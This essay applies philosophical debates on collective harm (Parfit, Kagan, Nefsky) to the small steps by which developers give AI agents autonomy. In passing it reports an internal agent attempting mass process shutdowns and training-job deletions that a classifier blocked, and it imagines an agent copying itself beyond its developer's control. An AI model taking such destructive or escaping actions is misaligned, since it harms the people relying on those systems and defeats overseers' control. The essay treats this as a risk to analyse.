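# Whether any single small step of AI autonomy can make a difference to catastrophe

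## The harmless torturers and the steps by which AI systems gain autonomy

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run code, edit files, send messages or buy things in pursuit of a goal that a person has given it. Developers often begin by requiring a person to approve each action, then relax this rule a little at a time. Each time, they can say that the change is too small to affect whether AI leads to catastrophe, which here means harm on the scale of mass death or the permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about the similar question of whether many acts can together do great harm when none of them seems to make a difference alone.

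Suppose a developer is about to remove one confirmation prompt from a coding agent. The agent currently asks for approval before installing any new software package, and the user nearly always gives it. A colleague asks whether the change is safe. The developer replies that it cannot affect whether AI leads to catastrophe, because the outcome will be the same with or without one prompt.

Something like this happened in 2026, though the defence was different. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for approval before every file write and operating system command. In March, *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced an optional mode without those requests, explaining that nobody could start a large task and walk away under the old default. In August, Anthropic made the new mode the default for individual and team subscribers. A second model, called a classifier,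 now checks proposed actions in place of the user and sorts them into safe and risky.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic argued that the change made users safer. Users had been approving 97% of prompts, many of them probably by reflex. When a research vendor slipped one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been more careless than usual because they were in a mock environment, not working on their own projects, but the gap is large. This evidence, however, concerns harms like wiped databases and leaked passwords. Nobody can run the same trial for catastrophe, and in that case a developer is likely to fall back on the other defence, that one prompt is too small to matter.

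### The torturers and the drops of water

The best-known version of the problem is a two-part story in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, who start each day in mild pain. In the first part, which Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim. No single turn changes the pain in a way the victim can notice, but by the thousandth turn the victim is in severe pain.

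The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. When all of them have pressed, every victim is in the same severe pain as before, yet no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit holds that each of these Harmless Torturers acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days. It is hard to disagree, but it is also hard to say what is wrong with pressing the button.

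The philosopher Julia Nefsky simplifies the case in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* (2015). Her version has one victim and an electric shock machine with a dial. At the lowest setting, no current flows. Each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up one notch, which adds too little current for the victim to feel any change, but at the top setting the victim is in agony. The dial makes it clear that each turn changes the current, so this is an imperceptible-difference case, in which each act changes something underlying by too little for anyone to feel.

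Parfit also gave a counterpart to the story, adapted from Jonathan Glover, in which the small acts help people instead of harming them. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, in great pain from thirst. A thousand altruists each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will take it to the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, about a drop. A man could tell a drop from no water at all, so Parfit supposes that a hundred altruists have already poured. After that, none of the men could notice whether any one further pint was added.

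The men share the water equally, so if one altruist keeps his pint, each man drinks a drop less and none goes without. As Parfit points out, this makes it false that each altruist in effect gives one man one pint. The example also leaves out cruelty. One might condemn the torturers for it whatever their buttons do, but the altruist who keeps his pint bears the men no ill will, so if he has done wrong, it must have something to do with the water. In this respect, developers who extend an agent's permissions are more like him than like the torturers.

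### The no-difference argument

Nefsky calls these collective harm cases: many acts together cause serious harm, though no single act seems to make a difference. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives ordinary examples. In one, smoke from thousands of factories spreads so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one plant. In another, a fishing village can always catch one more fish without endangering the stock, but catching several dozen more will crash it. In all these cases, the person about to act can argue that their act will make no difference. For a torturer, the argument runs as follows.

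1. Whatever the other torturers do, the victims will be in just as much pain if I press my button as if I do not.
2. The effects of an act give a reason against it only if the outcome would be less bad without it.
3. So the effects of pressing my button give me no reason not to press it.

Every torturer can use this argument. The first can use it because a victim in mild pain cannot tell one more notch from none. The last can use it too, because the victims are already in severe pain and one more notch feels no different to them. A thousand people reason validly from the same two premises, all of them press, and a thousand victims end up in severe pain. The developer with the confirmation prompt can make the same argument about a small step of AI autonomy.

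Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and Nefsky sorts the replies by which one they reject. Some philosophers deny premise 1 and argue that the single act does make a difference, or at least might. Kagan, for example, thinks that some act in the series must. Others grant premise 1 but deny premise 2. They look for a reason against the act that does not depend on the difference it makes, such as fairness to others or membership in a group that does harm. One could also accept the conclusion, but would then have to accept that no step in any series is open to objection because of its effects, however long the series and however bad its end.

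### Steps of autonomy

A step of autonomy is one decision that lets an AI system do more without human approval. Removing a confirmation prompt is the smallest kind. Others include:

- Longer unsupervised runs. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the longest stretches for which Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds.
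- Network access. An agent that could only work on the files of one machine may now open web pages, download software and contact other services.
- Permission to spend. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents, Anthropic found some that traded cryptocurrency for profit, although the company could not tell whether the trades were real.
- Permission to merge code, that is, to put the agent's own changes into the version of a program that other people use. The same sample contained agents that sent bug fixes straight to live web applications.
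- Work on successor models, such as writing training code or running the experiments behind the next generation. Agents already work close to this machinery. Anthropic describes one inside the company that tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of running software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier stopped it.

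Users, as well as developers, take steps that give AI systems more autonomy. Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code runs lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, and that people who had used it for 750 sessions let it act without any approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newcomers. This section is about the developer's steps, which are decisions about what the system may do and what it does by default.

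Suppose an agent gains autonomy through 1,000 such steps. Before step 1, a person approves every action it takes. After step 1,000, it runs for months, spends money, merges code and trains its successors without anyone's approval. No single step is big enough to prompt a review meeting. Suppose also that taking all 1,000 steps makes catastrophe considerably more likely than taking none. The example doesn't specify how much more likely, or how many of the steps any one developer takes.

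Steps of autonomy interact, unlike the notches on the torturer's dial, which are all alike. Network access matters little for an agent that stops after every action and a good deal more for one that works all night, so the risk a step adds may depend on which steps came before it.

### Thresholds, expected harm and two measures of risk

A threshold is a point in a series at which one more act causes a harm that would not otherwise have occurred. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, gives the example of a chicken farm that expands when sales rise by twenty-five birds. Most purchases then change nothing, but the one that brings the increase to twenty-five makes the farm expand. A collective harm case with at least one threshold is called a triggering case. If the 1,000 steps have a threshold, catastrophe follows if developers take a particular step, perhaps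 the 640th, but not if they stop just before it.

Developers, like shoppers buying from a farm, seldom know whether their own act will be the one that crosses a threshold, but they can consider its expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) gives the example of an act with a one-in-five chance of killing five people, which has an expected harm of one death. If the act also has an even chance of saving twenty people, its expected benefit is ten lives saved, for a net benefit of nine. Very small probabilities can matter in such sums. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considers an American voter with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the result affects two hundred million Americans, the expected benefit of the vote is twice what the average citizen would gain from the better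 candidate's victory.

People who assess AI systems also distinguish between absolute risk, which is the whole risk that a system or an industry poses, and marginal risk, which is the difference in risk between acting and some stated baseline. Older industries often limit absolute risk. US aviation, for example, limits the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

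AI companies increasingly report marginal risk instead, measured against different baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), lists baselines such as human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Anthropic's trial of its classifier was also a marginal comparison, and its baseline was a human who clicks through prompts.

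Williams and colleagues think it is sensible in general to measure marginal risk, partly because it is easier to measure than absolute risk. But they worry that increases too small to notice can accumulate. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, have the same worry about companies that compare each new model with the riskiest ones already available. Every model may look safe by that comparison while the total danger becomes unacceptable. Similarly, if each of the thousand torturers compared the victim's pain only with the pain at the previous setting, they would all report no change, even though the victim ended up in severe pain.

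The no-difference argument requires a comparison with what would have happened without the step. A company that reports a small increase over last year's model is making a different comparison, so its report can be true without showing whether its latest step made a difference.

### Whether a step changed the outcome, raised the probability, or was wrong

When the developer says that removing the prompt "cannot matter", they could mean that the step will not change the outcome, that it will not make catastrophe more probable, or that there is nothing wrong with taking it. The first claim can be true when the other two are false. Venkatesh mentions someone who points a gun at another person and pulls the trigger when only one chamber is loaded. If the hammer falls on an empty chamber, the outcome is the same as if nobody had fired, but the act still raised the probability of a death and was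 wrong. Similarly, months without an incident after the prompt is removed are evidence that the removal did no harm in those months, but much weaker evidence that it added no risk.

An act can also turn out badly without being a mistake. Parfit calls an act objectively right if it is what one ought to do knowing all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what one ought to do given what one has reason to believe. In his example, floodwater is rising on ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Closing gate 1 saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B; closing gate 2 does the reverse. Closing gate 3 saves nine in either case. Closing gate 1 or gate 2 would save five on average, so the rescuers should close gate 3, even though they can be certain that one of the other gates would have saved one more life. A developer who must decide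 before knowing all the relevant facts is in the same position and should do what is subjectively right.

An act may be wrong even if it neither changes the outcome nor makes it more likely. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Since the other was certain to fire, neither shooter made the man's death more likely. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly.

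### How developers differ from the torturers

Each Harmless Torturer presses a button only once. A developer may take dozens or hundreds of the 1,000 steps, which makes its case closer to the Bad Old Days, when each torturer turned one victim's switch a thousand times. Parfit needs no subtle theory to explain why those torturers acted wrongly, since each one's acts together put a victim in severe pain. Whether a developer can honestly call one of its steps negligible depends partly on how far it has to add up its own steps in this way.

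The torturers know that the day will end in severe pain, whereas developers do not know whether the series of steps will end in catastrophe. Parfit's remarks on small chances suggest that this uncertainty makes the developers' position harder to defend. He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. Each of a reactor's many components has that chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With many components in many reactors, it does not take long to run the risk a million times. Parfit grants that one can plausibly say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not that a very small chance is no chance.

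One flaw in the comparison with reactors is that engineers can estimate how often valves fail by testing them until they do. Williams and colleagues observe that there is too little evidence to estimate the absolute risk of AI catastrophes, and a developer who calls the risk from one missing prompt "one in a million" has probably not measured it.

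## Kagan's argument that some step must make a difference

Parfit and Kagan both deny the first premise of the no-difference argument, but they disagree about how one press of a torturer's button could matter. Parfit thinks every press does a little harm that nobody notices. Kagan doubts that pain can get worse without anyone noticing, and argues that some presses must change how the victims feel.

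### Parfit on pain that gets worse unnoticed

Parfit argues from the drops of water, at the stage where a hundred altruists have poured and each wounded man will drink a tenth of a pint. He sets out two plausible assumptions:

- (A) Someone's pain cannot get better or worse if he could not possibly notice any difference.
- (B) "At least as bad as" is transitive for pains. If a man's pain is at least as bad in a second outcome as in the first, and at least as bad in a third as in the second, then it is at least as bad in the third as in the first.

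When one more altruist adds a pint, none of the wounded men can notice the change, so by (A) each man's thirst is at least as painful as before. The same is true of each later pint, so by (B) his thirst remains at least as painful as it was when only a hundred altruists had poured. After nine hundred more pints, he has a whole pint to drink, yet (A) and (B) together imply that the extra water has not eased his thirst. That is absurd, so either (A) or (B) must be false.

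Parfit rejects (A). He counts a pain as worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or more strongly wants it to stop, and he thinks someone can mind a pain slightly more without being able to tell. People make small mistakes about their other experiences, so he sees no reason why they could not make them about pain. This gives him a case against the Harmless Torturers, because each press adds about a thousandth of a day's torment to each of a thousand victims. In total, that is as much suffering as each torturer used to inflict on one victim.

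Parfit saw that not everyone would accept this sum. Suppose that only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already, from natural causes, in about as much pain as five hundred turns of the switch would cause. He presses his button once. If each press is wrong because of the suffering it adds, this one is as wrong as any other. Parfit was inclined to agree, but he knew many people who thought the lone torturer did nothing wrong, so in 1984 he preferred to rest his case on what the torturers do together. By 1988 he had decided to judge the single acts. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit imagines that a torturer's innocent nephew makes the lone press, and asks how it could matter whether other torturers or a flash of lightning had half-primed the machines.

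Pain may be a poor example to build on. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, points out that typical unnoticed harms, such as low doses of dangerous chemicals, do not hurt. She would ask whether an act raises someone's risk, while Parfit asks only whether it does harm. One of her examples is the roughly 400,000 American servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors blamed the tests for injuries and deaths, but courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because claimants could hardly prove that they had received all the exposures that together do perceptible damage. The government argued in its defence that the other exposures had not happened.

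A step of autonomy is more like one of those doses than like a notch on the torturer's dial, because nobody feels it but it may add a risk. But the dispute about pain still matters here, because Kagan developed his argument that some act must make a difference after finding Parfit's answer unsatisfactory.

### Kagan's two kinds of case

Kagan is defending consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. The case of the torturers is a bigger problem for consequentialists than for most people. The torturers' acts seem wrong precisely because of their results, yet a consequentialist apparently cannot condemn any single one of those acts.

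Kagan allows that some harms may go unnoticed, since there may be more to a good life than how it feels, but he thinks that appealing to such harms does not work for pain. In his version of the story, a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine, and 778 of them have flipped theirs. The victim cannot feel any difference between 777 flipped switches and 778. The last switch raised the current, and perhaps the victim's neurons now fire a little faster, but Kagan sees nothing bad in either change if the victim feels no worse. He doubts that it makes sense to say that the pain has increased. Kagan thinks pain is bad because of how it feels, while Parfit thinks it is bad because of how much the victim minds it. It is easier to believe that someone could be slightly wrong about how much they mind a pain than about how it feels.

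So Kagan looks for another way to condemn the acts, and begins by asking how collective harm cases can arise. He finds two ways: imperceptible-difference cases, like the torture machine, and triggering cases, in which a single act can do all the damage.

The fishing village looks like a triggering case, because the fish stock recovers fully until it crashes. The factory smoke could be of either kind. If the smoke is poisonous, a particular molecule may make a person ill. If it only darkens the sky, nobody could see the difference that one speck makes, so the case seems to involve imperceptible differences. Kagan also allows for mixed cases, with several triggers and small changes in between.

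*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which lists an AI arms race among collective action problems, says of overfishing that one person's actions "won't make much of a difference". On Kagan's account, that is probably true of any given fisher, but no fisher can be sure that it is true of him. The philosopher Richard Chappell defends a similar position in a blog post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He thinks that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes, and that the expected value is much the same in both cases.

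### The butcher and his crates

Kagan's main example of a triggering case is a supermarket butcher. The butcher does not call the farm whenever someone buys a chicken, but he has to track his sales to avoid running out. Suppose chickens come in crates of 25. When he has sold 25, he orders another crate, and the farm raises and slaughters 25 more birds. Whether he has sold 7, 13 or 23 does not affect his order.

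If a light over the counter turned yellow after 24 sales and flashed red at the 25th, a customer who saw green could buy a chicken knowing that no bird would suffer for it, while one who saw yellow would know that buying a chicken would cause 25 birds to suffer. Real counters have no such light, so the customer knows only that the purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 birds. The expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher did telephone the farm after every sale. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs the customer's pleasure in eating it, in which case the customer should buy something else.

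The argument does not depend on the number 25, which is invented. The butcher may reorder after 50 sales, after 144, or when roughly a crate's worth has gone, and the farm may respond only to many such orders. He still orders roughly as many birds as he has sold, because he wants neither empty shelves nor rotting chickens. If he reorders after every T sales, a purchase has about a 1 in T chance of affecting about T chickens, so the expected harm is still about one chicken's suffering.

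Kagan then argues that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the size of the cohort, his term for everyone who buys a chicken that day. This corrects the account so far, which treats the 25th customer as the one who makes the difference. Suppose 67 people buy chickens. The butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if only 66 had bought, so none of the 67 purchases made a difference. That includes the 50th, which made the light flash red, because without it the next customer would have set off the same order. If 75 people buy, the butcher orders three crates. He would have ordered only two if any one of them had stayed away, so every purchase made a difference, including the first.

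The correction does not remove the expected harm. A customer who has no idea how many others will buy has no reason to think the total is more or less likely to be an exact multiple of 25 than to leave any of the other 24 possible remainders. The customer therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a cohort in which not buying would have spared 25 birds.

Kagan also gives a general formula. Suppose that n people act, that together they do harm of size B and good of size g, and that each does an equal part of the good. Suppose too that each has a 1 in n chance of being the one who brings about the harm. Compared with not acting, the net expected value of one person's act is then

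(1/n)(g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n)(g/n) = (g − B)/n.

The first term covers the case where the act triggers the harm, and the second covers the case where it does not. The result is negative whenever the harm outweighs the good. If fifty villagers each take an extra fish worth $10 and the resulting crash costs the village $50,000, then g is $500, B is $50,000, and each extra fish has an expected value of minus $990. If the harm comes in several stages, each trigger does less harm, but each act is proportionally more likely to hit one, so the expected value is still negative.

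In Kagan's formula, B/n represents a small chance of doing the whole harm, although it looks like an equal share of the blame. It falls to zero if the person acting learns that there is no such chance, whereas a share of the blame would stay the same. Kagan rejects counting by equal shares. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each gets credit for five lives under that method, and the fifth could use that credit to justify not saving someone else who then dies.

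Kagan accepts that most of the acts he condemns do not turn out badly. In his first, simplified version of the case, 24 of every 25 purchases harm no chickens. He says only that, according to a consequentialist, the customers should not have bought the chicken given what they knew, and he leaves open whether that amounts to calling the purchase wrong. He is judging the acts by what Parfit calls subjective rightness.

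### Why there must be a perceptible difference somewhere

None of this would help with a pure imperceptible-difference case. If there is no chance at all that flipping a switch affects what the victim feels, the expected harm is zero, and any small benefit to the person flipping it is enough to justify doing so in consequentialist terms. Kagan admits that such cases would be a serious problem for consequentialists, but he argues that they are impossible. His argument is a reductio, which assumes that such a case is possible and derives a contradiction.

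1. Suppose that no two neighbouring settings of the torture machine, from 0 to 1,000, feel different to the victim.
2. At setting 0 no current flows. Asked whether he is in pain, the victim says "no".
3. Setting 1 feels the same to him as setting 0, so there too he must say "no". A different answer would indicate that he felt a difference.
4. Setting 2 feels the same as setting 1, so he must say "no" again, and so on up the dial. At setting 1,000 he must still say "no".
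5. But at setting 1,000 he is in agony, and he says "yes".
6. The supposition is therefore false. At least one pair of neighbouring settings must draw different answers, and those two settings feel different.

Making the notches finer does not avoid the conclusion, because the same reasoning works for a million settings. It also works for any two settings that the victim can tell apart. One can set the machine to each setting between them and ask him whether it feels the same as the first. Strictly, the question is what he would say if the machine were at a given setting, not what he says as someone turns the dial, because a constant current may hurt more the longer it runs.

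Kagan expects the victim's answers to become gradually more hedged, so he does not ask anyone to accept the implausible claim that one notch could take a person from no pain to pain. At first the victim says "no" without hesitating, then "no" with less confidence, and later that he may be in some very mild discomfort that he would not call pain. But there must be some first setting at which he no longer gives the flat "no" of setting 0. The change could be as slight as reporting mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

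A critic could reply that the victim might never find a difference between two neighbouring settings, however long he compares them. Kagan thinks he may be making the wrong comparison. Settings 66 and 67 may seem identical side by side even though 66 feels just like setting 0 and 67 does not. Similarly, two complicated drawings can look alike until each is compared with a third. If someone still refuses to call such a difference perceptible, Kagan is content to say that the victim feels different in the two settings, because the feeling is what matters morally.

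The argument is weakest where it infers what the victim feels from what he says. Kagan defends this inference by saying that the answers are immediate, spontaneous reports of experience. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, objects that a person's words may respond to things other than feelings. Tissue damage, for example, might make someone more likely to say "it hurts" at one setting than at the next, even if the two feel the same. Hedden describes an earlier and more careful version of the argument by McCarthy and Arntzenius, which still depends on the victim's descriptions but gives him unlimited time to try every setting repeatedly and write down his best description of each.

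Hedden therefore leaves the reports out of the argument. If one setting is exactly as painful as a second, and the second exactly as painful as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. So if every setting were exactly as painful as the one below it, the top setting would be exactly as painful as no current at all. It obviously is not, so at least one setting differs in painfulness from the one below, whether or not the victim can know it. The same reasoning applies to fairness and anything else that comes in degrees.

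This repair allows differences in pain that the victim cannot detect, which Kagan set out to avoid. Hedden accepts such differences, as Parfit did, and argues that some animals may have too little ability to examine their own states to tell slight pain from moderate pain, or to make any such judgement at all. It would be strange to conclude that the difference between slight and moderate pain did not matter to them.

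Nefsky's more basic complaint is that Kagan presents as a simple proof what is really a version of the sorites, the ancient puzzle about which grain turns a pile of sand into a heap. Barnett, in *No Free Lunch*, tries to get around this complaint with a different kind of argument.

### How much the argument would establish

If the reductio works, it shows that at least one notch makes a difference, but it gives no way to find out which. It also doesn't show how many notches make a difference or how large the largest difference is. The torturer who flips the 779th switch learns only that he can't rule out that his switch makes a difference. Kagan's paper ends by answering the question in its title with "I might."

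A step can also make an outcome different without making it worse. Hedden points out that two things can be on a par, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not exactly equal. A job in philosophy and a job in journalism may be on a par, since adding $100 to one salary need not settle which is better. Hedden imagines a torture machine that alternates between throbbing and burning pain as its intensity rises. If a slightly stronger burning pain is on a par with a slightly weaker throbbing one, no setting is worse than the one before it, although the last is far worse than the first. This problem does not arise for the ordinary machine, because only the intensity of the pain varies. It might arise for climate change, since a little more warming helps some people and hurts others in ways that are hard to weigh against each other.

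Even then, Hedden does not excuse the torturers. If a torturer thinks every possible number of other people flipping their switches is equally likely, then flipping and not flipping give the same chance of each setting, except that flipping might produce the worst setting and not flipping might leave the machine off. On one theory of how to choose between options on a par, this difference is enough to forbid flipping.

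Kagan makes one large exception, for people who know that their act will make no difference. Suppose a customer learns from a reliable source that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. If the customer buys one, the total will be 67, which does not trigger a reorder, so no extra chicken will suffer. The expected harm is zero, and a consequentialist has no objection unless the purchase encourages other people to eat chicken. Kagan concedes that some readers will find this disappointing, but he thinks it follows from caring about results.

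The exemption is narrow in one respect, because it requires the customer to know both where the thresholds are and how many others will buy. A customer who knew only one of these would still have a chance of making the difference. Hedden adds that as people learn more about both, the expected harm of their own act will usually fall towards zero, though it will rise in the rare case where the act is at a threshold.

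### From chickens to steps of autonomy

A triggering structure is easy to imagine in AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes how an AI model could help with a cyberattack on an unfamiliar target without doing anything forbidden. Each piece of assistance is acceptable by itself, but one piece can remove a critical bottleneck and make the attack feasible. Permissions could work the same way. An agent that can already run for days and spend money might then gain the network access that lets it copy itself to machines its developer does not control.

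Suppose the series of 1,000 steps has such a threshold, and a developer is about to take one step without knowing where the threshold is. On Kagan's reasoning, the developer can say that the step will probably make no difference, but can't rule out that it will. Because a catastrophe would be so harmful, that remaining chance could decide whether the step is justified. How much further the reasoning applies depends on several things that are true of the chickens but may not be true of AI.

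The first is the developer's ignorance. Kagan gives the customer a 1 in 25 chance by assuming no special information and treating every remainder as equally likely. This is reasonable for the butcher, who reaches a new threshold every 25 sales. But a catastrophe might have only one threshold, and a developer who knows nothing about it cannot simply infer a chance of 1 in 1,000, because the true chance depends on how likely the whole series is to stop at exactly that point. Parfit similarly warns against assuming that all patterns of votes in an election are equally likely. The developer's ignorance may also be only partial. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often know enough about safety margins to put their chance of making a difference much lower than this kind of calculation suggests.

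Kagan's shift from the place in the queue to the size of the cohort also depends on the chickens being interchangeable. If steps of autonomy were interchangeable too, with a threshold at 640, and developers took all 1,000, then each step would be like a purchase on the day when 67 people bought. Leaving out any one of them, even the 640th, would still leave 999. A developer certain that the other steps would go ahead regardless would then be in much the same position as a buyer who got the call from the Friends of Chicken Consumption. But real steps differ. If the catastrophe could happen only through an agent with network access, withholding that one permission might prevent it even if developers took the other 999 steps. A developer could not learn this by counting steps, and would have to work out what that permission lets the agent do in combination with the others.

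Kagan also stipulates that B is larger than g, which makes the result negative, because nobody would be troubled by a series of acts that did more good than harm. That may not hold for autonomous AI. Many people expect great benefits from it, and B has to be discounted before comparing it with g, since taking all 1,000 steps makes the catastrophe more likely but not certain. Someone who thinks the whole series is worth its risks can therefore accept everything Kagan says about thresholds and still take the next step. But they then have to defend the series as a whole instead of relying on the no-difference argument.

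Finally, a developer who claims Kagan's exemption needs the two facts that the caller supplied, or good substitutes for them. A test showing that an agent behaves the same with and without a confirmation prompt is useful, but it doesn't show where a threshold lies or which further permissions the agent will have next year. The claim is more believable for an agent that edits text files on a disconnected computer and has no other tools, because its developer can trace everything a missing prompt would allow and find that none of it comes close to causing a catastrophe. That finding would no longer hold if the computer were connected to the internet, even with no further change to the prompt.

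## Nefsky's objection that harm can grow without a threshold

Kagan's proof that some notch must make a difference closely resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps, which few people would accept as proof that a single grain can make a heap. Nefsky built her reply to Kagan, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), around this resemblance. She argues that a series of acts might take someone from comfort to agony without any one of them making a difference, and she calls this a non-triggering case. In such a case, no torturer has any chance of making a difference, so the expected harm of pressing the button would be zero.

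One of Nefsky's examples is the fishing village, which Kagan treats as a triggering case. In a passage quoted in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, she suggests that there may be "no precise triggering point", because no sharp boundary separates a population that can replenish itself from one that can't. The stock would then fail the way a man goes bald, and asking which lost fish ruined it would make no more sense than asking which lost hair made him bald.

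### The paradox of the heap

One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain to something that isn't a heap doesn't seem to make it one. So two grains are not a heap, nor are three, and repeating the step apparently proves that ten million grains aren't a heap either. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) connects it with vague terms, which have blurred boundaries. "Bald", "tall", "old" and "blue" are also vague, and each leads to the same kind of paradox. Since heaps exist, something must be wrong with the reasoning, but philosophers still disagree about what.

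### Reports of pain and pain itself

Kagan infers that what the victim feels must change wherever his answer changes, but Nefsky objects that his answer can change even when the feeling doesn't. In Gunnemyr's (2021) reconstruction of her point in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, the pain increases in very fine steps, but the victim may say only "yes" or "no". He has to stop saying "no" at some point, and where he stops may reflect the limited choice of answers more than anything special about that setting.

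The victim need not contradict himself. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, imagines asking him at each setting whether it feels just like the one before and whether he is in pain. At setting 400, say, he answers that it feels the same as 399 and that he is not in pain. At 401 he answers that it feels the same as 400 and that he is in pain. Spiekermann sees no mistake in these answers. The victim would be wrong to think that nothing had changed since the machine was off, but he can notice that he is now in pain without being able to tell which increase caused it.

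Nefsky has a further argument that bears on the hedged answers Kagan allowed for, which shift only slightly. She imagines a meter that registers only whole kilovolts, while someone raises the voltage one nanovolt, or a trillionth of a kilovolt, at a time. Once the voltage is within the meter's margin of error, the display could change from 0 to 1 at any moment. Some mechanical or environmental disturbance is the most likely cause of the change, so we cannot say that the display would have stayed at 0 without the last nanovolt. She thinks the same may be true of the torturers. If the victim gets worse just after a notch, something else might have made him worse even without that notch.

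This is the weakest part of her case. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, Richard Yetter Chappell replies that she confuses the last nanovolt before the change with the one on which the change depended. Given the disturbance that actually occurred, there must be a lowest voltage at which it would have changed the display, and he concludes that some nanovolt, perhaps a much earlier one, was responsible. That goes too far, because if the voltage was already well above the minimum, leaving out any single nanovolt would have made no difference, just as no single purchase mattered on the day when 67 people bought chickens.

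Nye, in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, makes the safer reply that the last nanovolt probably made no difference but still had some chance of making one. That chance is enough to make the meter an ordinary triggering case with some noise. The display has to jump because it can read only 0 or 1, so the example doesn't show whether pain also has to jump, which is the question it was supposed to help with.

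### Underlying quantities and harm

In her 2011 paper, Nefsky argued that a tiny difference in something that causes harm need not be a difference in harm, and she returns to the point in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. She therefore rejects an argument that doesn't rely on the victim's answers, which is that every notch must add a little pain because every notch adds some current and current causes pain.

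Nefsky is responding to the philosopher John Broome, who argues that some harms of climate change build up continuously. As the sea rises, it gradually washes away farmland and families grow hungrier. Broome thinks each emission makes this imperceptibly worse for a great many people, and that these small effects add up to something that matters. Nefsky replies that a continuous process may go on just the same without one person's contribution. Even if one ordinary act did raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre, about a hundredth of the width of an atom, it wouldn't follow that anyone was worse off.

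Spiekermann puts the distinction more formally by treating harm as a function of an underlying quantity, which he calls the impact. Every contribution increases the impact. As the impact rises, harm may stay level but never falls. A voltage, for example, is neither good nor bad in itself, so connecting it with something bad requires a further principle, such as the hedonist's principle that pain is bad.

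Spiekermann also considers an example that supports the other side. He cuts a piece of butter in half, and the two halves feel equally heavy. A precise scale would show that one is slightly heavier, and it would be crazy to insist that they weighed the same because they felt the same. Perhaps we should measure harm the same way, with instruments and theory instead of feelings. But a scale measures weight itself, while a voltmeter wired to the torture machine measures voltage rather than harm. Spiekermann has some sympathy for the proposal, but he notes that its defenders must explain why an act is wrong when nobody experiences any of its consequences.

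Nefsky is right that we cannot infer the amount of harm directly from the amount of current. But a thousand notches do cause agony, so the pain must depend on the current in some way. Her point leaves open what a single notch contributes.

The evidence about AI agents has the same gap. Claude Code's longest unattended runs have grown, for example, and this may contribute to risk. But Anthropic's figures alone don't establish whether the additional minutes brought a catastrophe any closer.

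### A sorites argument in the form of a proof

Kagan's argument can do without the victim's answers. Gunnemyr sets out a version that Nefsky considers:

1. With no switches flipped, the victim is not in pain.
2. Suppose that he cannot perceive the difference between any two neighbouring settings.
3. Then one more switch never takes him from no pain to pain.
4. So with all thousand switches flipped, he is not in pain.

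Because the victim is in agony, Kagan rejects the supposition that all neighbouring settings feel the same and concludes that at least one pair must feel different. Nefsky objects that Kagan is "giving a sorites argument as though it were a simple reductio proof". The same reasoning, applied to grains and a heap instead of switches and pain, leads to the conclusion that one grain can turn a non-heap into a heap. Perhaps it can, but most people would want a better reason to believe so than the sorites paradox.

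A reductio shows that something has gone wrong but not where, and philosophers have disagreed about where. Peter Unger accepted the absurd conclusion and held that there are no heaps. By the same reasoning, there would be no extreme pains. Bertrand Russell thought that arguments containing vague words are neither valid nor invalid. Michael Dummett accepted every step and concluded that vague words are incoherent. These responses are drastic, and Nefsky need not defend any of them. She objects that Kagan adopts one response to the paradox without ruling out the others.

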